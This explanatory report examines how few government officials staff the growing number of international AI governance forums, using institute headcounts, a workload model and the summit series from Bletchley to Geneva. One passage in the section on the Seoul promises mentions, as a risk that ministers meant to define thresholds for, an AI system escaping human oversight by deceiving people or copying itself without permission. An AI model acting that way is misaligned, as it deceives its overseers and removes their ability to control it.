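# The Limited Capacity of Government Officials Across Parallel International AI Governance Forums

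## Which officials work on AI internationally, and how many forums call on them

International AI governance is the work governments do together on artificial intelligence, such as agreeing on principles, comparing safety tests, writing technical standards and negotiating treaties. They do this in forums, which are recurring meetings, networks or processes where governments discuss or settle AI policy. Some forums belong to old organisations that have added AI to their work, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich economies. Others are only a few years old. All of them need civil servants who know enough about AI to prepare a national position, negotiate it and carry out the result. Official capacity, the working time of these civil servants, is scarce.

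*The AI Safety Institute International Network* is an early statement of the problem. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote it in October 2024 for the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Experts from nine countries and the European Union, most of which had or planned such an institute, were about to meet for the first time as a network. Allen and Adamson pointed out that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and the international standards bodies were already working on AI, and that all of them took time from a "small (though growing) community of government staff" with a credible claim to expertise. They had talked to officials in several institutes, but this is their judgement, and they did not count the staff or their hours. Several of the teams and the list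 of forums have since grown.

### Technical staff, policy staff and diplomats

The officials fall into three groups, and members of one group are poor substitutes for members of another. Technical staff are researchers and engineers, mostly in the institutes, who can say whether a proposed test of an AI system would measure anything. Policy staff in ministries for technology, business or digital affairs write the national position and know what domestic law allows. Diplomats work in foreign ministries and in missions to international organisations, and they know procedure and which wording another country will refuse.

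Allen and Adamson thought many forums had the wrong mix of officials. They wrote that diplomats often staff the big governmental initiatives and lack the technical expertise that the institutes have gathered. Their example was the code of conduct for AI developers issued in 2023 by the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies. The code instructs developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but offers little guidance on how. Writing that guidance takes people who have run evaluations. A well-attended forum can therefore still lack depth, the ability to get past general statements to specific, technically informed decisions.

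Expertise, staff hours and the attention of presidents and prime ministers are all scarce, but in different ways. A government can add hours by assigning more generalists to a negotiation, but this doesn't add expertise. Leaders can unblock a dispute in an afternoon, but they can also create months of work for officials in that time. Summits are good at getting leaders' attention but take up many staff hours. Having "too few people" can therefore refer to several different problems, and recruitment solves only some of them.

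In some governments, a few people hold much of the expertise. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) profiled Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister. In 2025 she had travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, the year before Australia opened its own institute. In September 2026 the British government gave her two more titles, vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the headline of the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). One career is not enough to generalise from, but the best-informed person a government could send to a foreign meeting may already have two jobs at home.

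### The main forums

The table covers the forums that take up most of this time. The second column gives the year each organisation or process began and, for older bodies, the year of their main early step on AI.

| Forum | Began (early AI step) | Members | Secretariat | Meetings, with 2026 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 2023 | Varies with the host; 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration | None permanent; the host government organises | New Delhi, February |
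| The network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | None permanent; member institutes share the work | Periodic, with joint tests in between |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI governance | 2025 | All UN member states | UN Secretariat | First session, Geneva, July |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | UN Secretariat | Reports to the Global Dialogue |
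| G7 | 1975 (2023) | Seven countries and the EU | None; the presidency rotates yearly | Évian, June, plus ministerial meetings |
| G20 | 1999 (2019) | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None; the presidency rotates yearly | Leaders' summit due in the United States, December |
| OECD | 1961 (2019) | 38 countries | Permanent, Paris | Committees and working parties all year |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | 1945 (2021) | Over 190 countries | Permanent, Paris | Governing bodies and AI ethics meetings |
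| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | 1865 (2017) | Over 190 countries | Permanent, Geneva | AI for Good summit, Geneva, July |
| Council of Europe | 1949 (2024) | 46 countries | Permanent, Strasbourg | Committee sessions all year |
| ISO/IEC joint committee on AI standards | 2017 | National standards bodies | The US national standards body | Two plenaries a year, with working groups between them |
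| African Union | 2002 (2024) | 55 countries | Permanent, Addis Ababa | Ministerial and expert meetings |
| ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states | 1967 (2024) | 11 countries | Permanent, Jakarta | Yearly meeting of digital ministers |

France takes part in ten of these: the summits, the network, the Global Dialogue, the G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU, the Council of Europe and, through its national standards body, the ISO/IEC committee. It also negotiates AI law inside the European Union. Kenya takes part in at least six: the summits, the network, the Global Dialogue, UNESCO, the ITU and the African Union. Some rows cover several meetings. The G7 has ministerial tracks as well as a leaders' summit, and the OECD has several expert groups that deal with AI.

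*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends overlapping forums as the best fit for a fast-moving technology, so having many of them is not necessarily a fault. But each forum needs officials to attend it, and the number of forums keeps growing.

The latest notable addition is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency (Élysée) published on 9 November 2026 after a remote meeting of leaders and company executives. According to *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, it was signed by the heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society organisations. The signatories committed to building a common approach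 to evaluating advanced models, holding everyone in the AI business accountable, and sharing information and early warnings. Others can still sign.

Criticism began within a day. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) noted that the French announcement also gave no timetable or penalties. The commitments matter more to officials than the missing penalties, because technical staff from several countries must write the common evaluation framework, and most of the people able to write it already work on evaluation methods in the network. Libnanews also reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's institute at the meeting and that his Japanese counterpart, Sanae Takaichi, cited hers.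 Neither country is among the six signatories that Sabah listed. Burnham also said he wanted AI near the top of the agenda when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027, which much the same British officials will have to work on.

The Paris Call will become a full forum if its signatories meet again. It would then be one more process alongside the summit series, which met in Paris in February 2025.

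### How many people there are

Published headcounts exist for the larger teams. They cover institutes and regulators, and leave out the diplomats and most of the policy staff.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest of its kind for which good figures exist. CSIS found in 2024 that the more established institutes each had about 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical. By May 2026, the British institute had roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute in the government's October 2026 budget package.

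The United States has the leading AI companies but a much smaller AI institute than Britain's. The institute's name has changed twice, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The best available guide to its size is Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, which gives the British institute more than three times as many staff. If that comparison used a British figure of about 100, the US centre had about 30 people. The US number could be higher if the British figure included the policy and operations teams.

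The US centre's funding was $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would double that to $20 million, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

Turnover has also weakened the centre. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a director whom the administration hired and dismissed within days in April, a successor who resigned after a few months, other departures, and no permanent leader by November. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Those three make up a tenth of the centre's staff of about thirty and probably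 hold more than a tenth of its experience. A year earlier, Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* (2025) reported between 440 and 600 layoffs across the Commerce Department, the centre's parent ministry. The cuts reached the standards agency that houses the centre, though a judge temporarily blocked them.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act and represents the EU in the network, has been growing. It had around 85 staff in December 2024, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), in which Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued for more than 200. The Commission later told the parliament that the office had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She was writing before August 2026, so the office had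 grown by about two-thirds in about twenty months or less.

Two units of the EU AI Office do most of its enforcement, one on regulation and compliance and the other on AI safety. They had 71 people between them when the office's new enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The European Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts during 2027, according to its recruitment notice (2026). Outside observers doubt that this is enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

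For the smaller institutes, the 2024 range of 20 to 30 remains the best guide, though it is a high estimate. It described the established institutes, when Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would create one. There are more institutes now. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Providing that help is also international work, but it does not appear on any forum's calendar.

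Recruitment limits how quickly these numbers can rise. Reuters reported in 2024 that Italy's data protection authority had tried to hire four AI experts and lost a dozen candidates, partly over pay. European agencies were then offering around $65,000 for AI posts, while the US Department of Homeland Security advertised $143,000. The British institute now pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000, and The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also describes obstacles other than pay, including rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep experts without a long history of UK residence out of classified discussions.

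Reorganisation also takes time. The Burnham government is disbanding the technology ministry that housed the British institute. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who expects any such change to take twelve months. He asked for assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum in the meantime.

None of these headcounts separates international work from domestic work, and domestic work clearly comes first. AI Office staff have a law to enforce. The US centre mainly tests models, although its listed tasks at NIST, its parent standards agency, also include representing American interests abroad and working on international standards. British institute staff test models before release and also answer to parliament. The Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though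 the delay may have had nothing to do with workload. A team of 100 might have the equivalent of five people available for forums, or twenty, and the published numbers don't show which. Growth in a safety team therefore doesn't imply equal growth in its capacity to serve international meetings. Most of the new European posts, for instance, are for enforcement.

### What one forum costs a government

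A forum's meeting may last only two or three days, but the officials who serve the forum start work months earlier and continue after the meeting.

Before a meeting, the host or secretariat circulates an agenda and usually a draft text. A policy official reads it, works out the country's position, asks the technical staff whether the proposals make sense, consults companies and researchers if there is time, and writes a brief for whoever will speak.

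Other ministries then have to clear the position. Justice has a say because of the law, trade because of market access, defence because of military uses, and finance if anything costs money. Any of them can reopen the text, which then goes back to the same official. EU members also coordinate with one another. Clearance can put people without technical knowledge in charge of a technical question. When the US administration was deciding what to do about Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, seven officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department weighed in, according to a Politico report relayed by Transformer. The government's own testing centre had only a peripheral part in the decision. That decision was domestic, but an international declaration on frontier AI passes through many of the same offices.

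Attendance, the visible part of the work, includes travel, side meetings with other delegations, and drafting sessions that may run late into the night. Diplomats and policy staff usually attend, and a technical expert joins them if the institute can spare one.

Between meetings, officials join drafting groups, take calls across time zones, answer questionnaires and comment on successive versions of a document. Technical forums do most of their substantive work this way. The network's founding statement, for example, mentions coordinating research, sharing information, developing best practice and exchanging or jointly developing model evaluations, none of which can be done in a conference session.

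Follow-through, the last stage, means carrying out what the meeting agreed and checking that it happened. Someone at home has to change the guidance, run the test, find the budget or report back to the next meeting. This stage is the easiest to drop because an unanswered questionnaire is much less noticeable than a minister's absence from a summit. This suggests that an overstretched team will tend to prioritise attendance over follow-through. Later sections test this inference against specific cases.

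Suppose, as an invented example, that a government has six officials who know AI policy well. Each works 220 days a year, for a total of 1,320 days. Domestic work takes 60 per cent of that time, which leaves 528 days for international work. Attending one forum for a year takes 25 days, including preparation and clearance. Intersessional work and follow-through take another 35, so serving a forum fully takes 60 days a year.

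With 528 days, the team can serve eight forums fully, which takes 480 days and leaves 48 spare. If ministers commit the country to twelve forums to avoid leaving seats empty, attendance alone takes 300 days. The remaining 228 days are enough to follow through on six forums, at 35 days each. Joining four more forums therefore reduces the number the country serves well from eight to six, and in the other six its officials attend and speak but do no follow-up work.

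In general, let *B* be the days available, *a* the days needed to attend a forum, *f* the further days needed to follow through, and *n* the number of forums joined. The number of forums served well is then the smaller of *n* and (*B* − *an*)/*f*, rounded down. While *n* is small, the team serves every forum well. Past a certain point, each new forum takes 25 days from follow-through, which needs 35 days per forum, so the number served well falls by about 0.7 on average. In this example, a team that joins a ninth forum still serves eight well, because its spare days cover the extra attendance. At fifteen forums it serves only four well. At twenty-one, attendance uses 525 of the 528 days and the team follows through on nothing.

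Hiring one more official adds 88 days of international work, enough to serve only about one and a half more forums.

The model's biggest omission is work that officials can reuse. A position written for the G7 may need only light editing for the OECD, and a single test protocol may satisfy both the network and a summit commitment. If reuse cut the time needed to attend each forum from 25 days to 15, twelve forums would take 180 days and leave 348, enough to follow through on nine. Joining twelve would then be better than joining eight. The result therefore depends on how much the forums overlap in substance and whether they accept each other's papers or require their own formats and wording.

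The model also treats the six officials as interchangeable, although the one who understands model evaluations cannot be in Geneva and New Delhi in the same week. It spreads the work evenly over the year, though the table above shows two large UN events in Geneva in the same month. It also gives every forum the same value, but a government might sensibly attend a dozen meetings to hear what others are planning, without intending to do much in most of them. Weak follow-through by such a government would be deliberate and would not be evidence of a staff shortage.

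## The AI summit series from Bletchley to Geneva

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, opened the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and promised another summit every six months so that governments could keep up with the technology. Only the second summit, in Seoul, came close to that timetable. Later summits have been further apart, covered more subjects and drawn far more people.

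| Summit | Dates | Gap since the last | Main subjects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | – | Safety of advanced AI | About 100 participants |
| Seoul, with Britain as co-chair | 21–22 May 2024 | 6½ months | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 20 governments on the participants' list |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 8½ months | Five workstreams | Over 1,000 participants |
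| New Delhi | From 16 February 2026 | 12 months | Seven themes | 600,000 recorded participants |
| Geneva (planned) | 21–22 June 2027 | 16 months | Two priorities | Not yet known |

The participant totals for Bletchley, Paris and Delhi come from Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, and they do not all measure the same thing. Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, so most of the 600,000 had no government role. The number of governments is a better guide to the load on officials. Bletchley's declaration had 28 countries and the EU behind it. France invited about 90 countries to Paris, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, and IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* puts the number at Delhi above 100, with more than 20 heads of state. (GovAI and IAPS are both research groups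 that work on AI policy.)

The longer gaps between summits are a relief for the officials who prepare them, because they leave more time for the work between meetings. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford University policy memo, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned that six-monthly summits without a permanent secretariat could become repetitive and make little progress on earlier promises. They added that frequent meetings are hardest on governments with few resources.

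The summits' growing agenda adds to officials' work. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* describes a Bletchley summit that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance, with safety as one part of the trust workstream. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* reported that Delhi's declaration had seven themes, including AI in science, training and energy efficiency. A government could presumably prepare for Bletchley with its few specialists in advanced AI and some diplomats. To prepare a full position for Paris, it also needed its labour, research and industry ministries. No government has published the hours it spent on either summit, so the net effect on workload is unknown.

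### Who took part in Seoul

In late April 2024, about three weeks before the Seoul summit, Reuters reported in an article carried by BusinessWorld that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend than had gone to Bletchley. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend, and the EU's three main technology commissioners were not going either. Brazil was still considering its invitation and mentioned a clash with a G20 event it was hosting that week.

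The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes Canada among 20 governments. Canada also joined nine other countries and the EU in a leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), from which the network of AI safety institutes grew. The Netherlands is not on the participants' list, but it signed the statement that ministers issued on the second day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Brazil is on neither list.

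Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. Eight of those countries are not listed as participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Either the participant list is incomplete or officials in those capitals approved the text without sending a delegation, which would have taken some days of reading and consultation but no travel. If they approved it from home, signing is weak evidence that a country had anyone free to work on what it signed.

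According to British records, Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, and Mexico and New Zealand signed only at Seoul. The records don't support Velasco, Martinet and colleagues' description of Seoul as a meeting of the same 28 participants as Bletchley.

Only Brazil's absence has a reported reason related to capacity. Hosting the G20 keeps a government's diplomats and ministers busy for a year, and the clash is good evidence that forums compete for the same weeks. But it doesn't establish whether Brazil lacked specialists, diplomats or an available minister. If other countries could sign without a listed delegation, the clash alone also doesn't explain why Brazil didn't sign.

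Reuters reported no reason from Canada or the Netherlands. Both changed position within a month, Canada to full participation and the Netherlands at least to a signature. They could hardly have added staff in that time. They more likely reconsidered the summit's value, and the format may have helped, because leaders met by video and only ministers met in person. China's representatives took part in the discussions but China did not sign, so not signing was a decision about the text.

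Seoul also suffered from its place in the series. The organisers had always thought of it as a small summit before the bigger one in Paris, which the French government had by then moved to 2025. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Reuters that it was skipping Seoul to concentrate on Paris. Governments may have reasoned the same way, though none said so.

### What became of the promises

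In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier AI system would be severe unless reduced, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. A system might help people without state backing to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, which was less than nine months away.

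The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft of the summit statement with no firm commitments and only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. On the second day, Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had hosted the first summit, signed the final statement. A year later, as IAPS noted, the New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI.

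A staff shortage could have contributed. Only people who have tested AI systems for dangerous capabilities can say where a threshold should lie, and in 2024 most of those in government worked in a few small institutes that were also developing their own testing and setting up the network. But neither RUSI nor IAPS cites staffing as a reason, and no government has publicly done so.

The change of host is better documented. France had placed safety within one of five workstreams, so thresholds had to share the agenda with the future of work and other topics. However, France and India had both agreed to the task when they signed the Seoul statement, and it still lapsed when they were hosts.

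Politics explains why leaders would not have adopted thresholds in February 2025, three weeks after a new American administration took office. It is a weaker explanation for the months before the American election, when the ministers' plan was still in force. The Seoul statement named no lead country, working group or secretariat for the task, so each of the 27 governments responsible could reasonably assign its few specialists to other work. This explanation is inferred from the statement's text, but it does not depend on a change of host or government, and it would apply even to a country with plenty of staff.

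Some of the summits' work has continued elsewhere. At Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to set their own risk thresholds, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on commitments from the summits. Unlike the summit series, the European Commission has a law to apply and an office to apply it.

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and that promise fared much better. An interim version came out before Seoul, the first full report before Paris, and the next one in February 2026, about two weeks before Delhi. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contribute under a chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and have full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate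 one representative to an advisory panel.

The report continued through the same changes of host and the same change in American policy as the work on thresholds. Most of its writers are outside government, so a participating country gives up only a little of one person's time. It also has a chair who is responsible for it and a fixed deadline. These features make a strong case for giving technical work to a standing group of outsiders. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a report on the evidence commits no government to anything, while a shared threshold would have defined for governments and companies when a system was too dangerous. Even a well-staffed group might have failed to set one. The report also appeared regularly without getting its subject into the Delhi declaration.

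In the programme for the leaders' session at Seoul, the UK government announced that a limited number of participants would have to give an update on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, but no such exercise has become a fixed part of the series. In February 2026, after Delhi, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* was still asking governments to evaluate progress on past commitments, partly to avoid agreeing to the same things again. Partnership on AI, which like the Global Network Initiative is a non-governmental organisation, pledged in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress from outside. Two or three competent officials could keep such a record without being AI specialists, so its absence is fairly good evidence that nobody in government has the job, rather than that expertise is scarce.

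### Tracking what the companies did

The best count of follow-through in the summit series covers companies. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, promising among other things to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a civil society group checked after the deadline and found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. IAPS found a year later that several signatories had still not published a framework, and that openness to outside evaluation was uneven.

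These numbers don't measure the capacity of governments. The signatories included some of the richest companies in the world, and a lack of staff is unlikely to excuse most of them. The tracker does show why the companies' promises were easy to check. Each company had promised a public document by a known date, so outsiders could see online whether it existed. The ministers had promised an ambition to develop proposals, and even a large team of civil servants would have trouble deciding whether a government had kept that promise.

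The companies took on lighter obligations at Delhi than at Seoul, where they had agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. At Delhi they agreed to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve evaluations in more languages and settings. These commitments are useful, but they leave government specialists with less to verify.

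### Whether a clear purpose brings senior people

Velasco, who worked for the Spanish government for over a decade, argued for a narrower series shortly before the Paris summit. Leaders and senior officials are already invited to the G7, the G20, the OECD's AI meetings, UNESCO's ethics forum, the World Economic Forum and the ITU's AI for Good. They cannot attend everything, she argues, and will skip a summit whose purpose they can't distinguish from that of the others. She recommends keeping the series mainly to advanced AI, giving companies and civil society a real role, and tying the agenda to the work of the AI safety institutes.

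She also argues that senior representatives cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one summit, so they either spread their attention thinly or neglect some subjects. As declarations on unrelated topics accumulate from summit to summit, governments find it hard to keep track of them, and a host with modest resources is less likely to build on them well.

Attendance has not matched the prediction. Delhi had the broadest agenda and drew more than 20 heads of state, while Seoul stayed much closer to the original purpose and had trouble attracting attendees. Leaders had reasons to go to Delhi that had little to do with the declaration. At the summit, the Indian government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, and the American delegation came to promote American chips and models.

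The rank of the two delegations that matter most for advanced AI changes the picture a little. The United States sent its vice president to Paris but the director of the White House science office to Delhi. China sent a vice minister to Delhi, with a smaller delegation and fewer announcements than in Paris. IAPS suggests this may be because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. The American delegation openly rejected global governance of AI, which may explain its lower rank, and neither explanation depends on the summits' purpose being unclear.

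Velasco's argument about depth has held up much better. IAPS found that the New Delhi Declaration consisted largely of aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. The Tribune counted 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it. A text that so many can endorse, and that repeats language they have already accepted, takes specialists little time to clear and leaves them little to carry out. The declaration may even have saved work, though it has less content as a result.

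Her worry about accumulating promises has also come true. Ministers at Seoul agreed that their institutes would collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. Canada, France and the Netherlands signed that text and have now made a similar promise in the Paris Call. The later promise may go further, but the three countries' officials now have to work out how the two promises relate to each other and to what the network is doing.

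### The Oxford proposals

In a January 2025 memo, a month before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed a new design for the series. The memo has thirty authors, who do not all agree with every recommendation. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had led the British government's work on Bletchley and was a lead negotiator for Seoul. Representatives of earlier organisers also attended a workshop that informed the memo. It is expert judgement from people who know how much work a summit takes, but some of them had a stake in the original design, which they had created.

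Holding one summit a year, with a technical meeting in between, would spare leaders' offices and diplomats one round of preparation a year compared with Sunak's timetable. The interim meeting would bring together ministers and technical experts from a core group of countries to review the science and check progress on earlier promises. These countries' specialists would gain a proper place to work but would also have another meeting to attend, so it is doubtful that they would save time unless the interim meeting replaced one of the network's meetings.

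A small lasting secretariat would keep a core team in place from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by the host. New hosts would not have to rebuild contact lists, procedures and records, and delegations would not have to search for what they had agreed two summits ago. According to the memo, countries with limited resources would probably benefit most. The posts would need funding, and if governments filled them by lending their own AI officials, part of the saving would be lost. The memo also considers a fully independent secretariat, perhaps inside an international organisation. This would offer the strongest continuity, in the memo's assessment, but it would need long negotiations and could run into distrust, since China, for example, is not a member of the OECD.

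Under a troika, the past, present and next hosts would plan together, and governments would choose each host two years ahead. A new host would learn from the people who had just run a summit. But hosting would become a commitment of several years, since a country would have to help before and after its own summit. A large foreign ministry can absorb the extra work, which could double the burden of hosting for a small one.

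Under a roadmap for several years, three successive hosts would agree on core subjects and intended results, as three successive EU presidencies do in their shared 18-month programme. Policy staff could then reuse a position written for one summit at the next, which would help a small team serve more forums. The hosts would have to agree early, and the roadmap could leave less room to react when the technology changes.

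The memo proposes two tracks. In one, countries with strong AI industries, rare expertise or relevant laws would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part. The other would be open to many more countries and would deal with the public benefits of AI. Governments outside the core group could then send generalists and leave the most technical negotiation to others, but they would lose influence. The memo's tentative list for the core track has 15 countries and the EU, with none from Africa or Latin America. It leaves out Kenya, a member of the network. The memo responds that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. But those institutions do not specialise in advanced AI, which is the memo's own reason for a separate track.

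*Schedules aligned with the United Nations.* The organisers would coordinate dates and share information with the UN and the network. Diplomats and travelling delegations would make fewer trips, and officials could use the same briefing twice. However, if alignment means holding two events in the same week, the same officials will have to prepare for both in the same month.

### What governments have adopted

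Velasco, Schuler and colleagues reviewed the series' progress in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026). The series had grown, and governments had announced hosts through 2028. It still depended on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which the reviewers thought limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated the case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

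At Delhi, Switzerland announced that it would host in 2027 and would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo. This gives the Emirates about the two years' notice that the memo recommended, which is an improvement. It is less clear how the series chooses its hosts. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explains that Switzerland expressed interest at Paris, then confirmed in January 2026 that it was willing to host and left the final decision to the Delhi summit. It had worked closely with India to prepare its plans.

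That collaboration has continued and somewhat resembles a troika, but with only two members. In October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, promised continuity between the two summits. At the start of December, Indian and Swiss officials held an official pre-summit event in Bengaluru on computing infrastructure, data sharing and AI for science. IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* describes the event but mentions no review of what governments had promised at Delhi or before, so frequent contact between the hosts may not include handing over follow-up work.

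The Swiss preparations show how much a summit host still has to set up for itself. The environment and communications ministry leads the work together with the foreign and economics ministries and other agencies, and the main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government brought in Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the preparations. Her appointment adds a senior person to the work without taking time from the few officials who know AI diplomacy.

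One of those is Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the Federal Office of Communications, who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI and led the negotiations on its AI convention. *Geneva as a stage*, an interview with the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), presents him as Switzerland's representative on international AI committees. His office is also coordinating the voluntary measures that will accompany Switzerland's planned AI legislation. In his Delhi speech, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) promised to try not to duplicate processes that already work, among which he listed the UN's Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good, UNESCO's ethics forum and the OECD. He has a personal interest in keeping that promise because he has to cover so many of these meetings.

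The Geneva summit is only partly aligned with the UN's calendar. It will run back to back with AI for Good, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, so delegations can attend both on one trip. However, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance will hold its next session in New York in May 2027, so a country that wants to attend all three will need people in New York and Geneva within about two months. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two strategic priorities, compared with Delhi's seven themes. These are prosperity for all and trustworthy, responsible and safe use, which together are broad enough to cover almost any AI topic.

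### The case for leaving hosts free

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues themselves raise a serious argument against most of these reforms. A host that can shape the summit has a reason to invest its prestige in it. Its leader calls other leaders, they come, and their presence gives negotiators a deadline and some leverage. A standard agenda run by a committee could turn the summit into one more meeting for deputy ministers. But they add that the British and French heads of government worked hard for their summits, and that this effort may have mattered more than the freedom to set the agenda.

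The later summits mostly support the argument. India chose its own themes, used the event to launch Indian AI models and attract investment, and hosted more than 20 heads of state. The Swiss Federal Council has said openly that it wanted a summit partly to strengthen the country's position as a centre for research and innovation. Without such benefits, fewer countries would volunteer to spend millions and a year of their officials' time.

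But the value of leaders' attention depends on what governments do with it. At Seoul it helped produce company commitments that outsiders could check. Many more leaders came to Delhi, but the main text contained nothing on the subject Britain had started the series to address. Letting hosts set the agenda seems to attract leaders, but it also lets each host drop the previous host's unfinished work. That wastes the time of the officials who prepared it, which matters because there are so few of them.

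The Oxford memo tries to limit this problem by dividing the agenda. A steering committee of core countries would set the programme on advanced AI, while the host would control the public-interest track and have the final say on what its summit delivers. The compromise would work only if the core countries wanted a common programme. The United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, came to Delhi to oppose global governance, and no secretariat can overcome that opposition through drafting. The memo made a similar point before Paris, calling sustained political will the main challenge and ranking institutional design second.

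Some of the six proposals need more political will than others. Two tracks and a shared roadmap require rivals to agree on who belongs in the core group and what it should discuss. A public register would list what governments have promised at each summit and what they have since done. It needs only a host willing to start it and a successor willing to take it over, and it would leave the theme, guest list and investment announcements to the host. Switzerland could begin one before June 2027 with a few generalist staff.

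## The network of AI safety institutes

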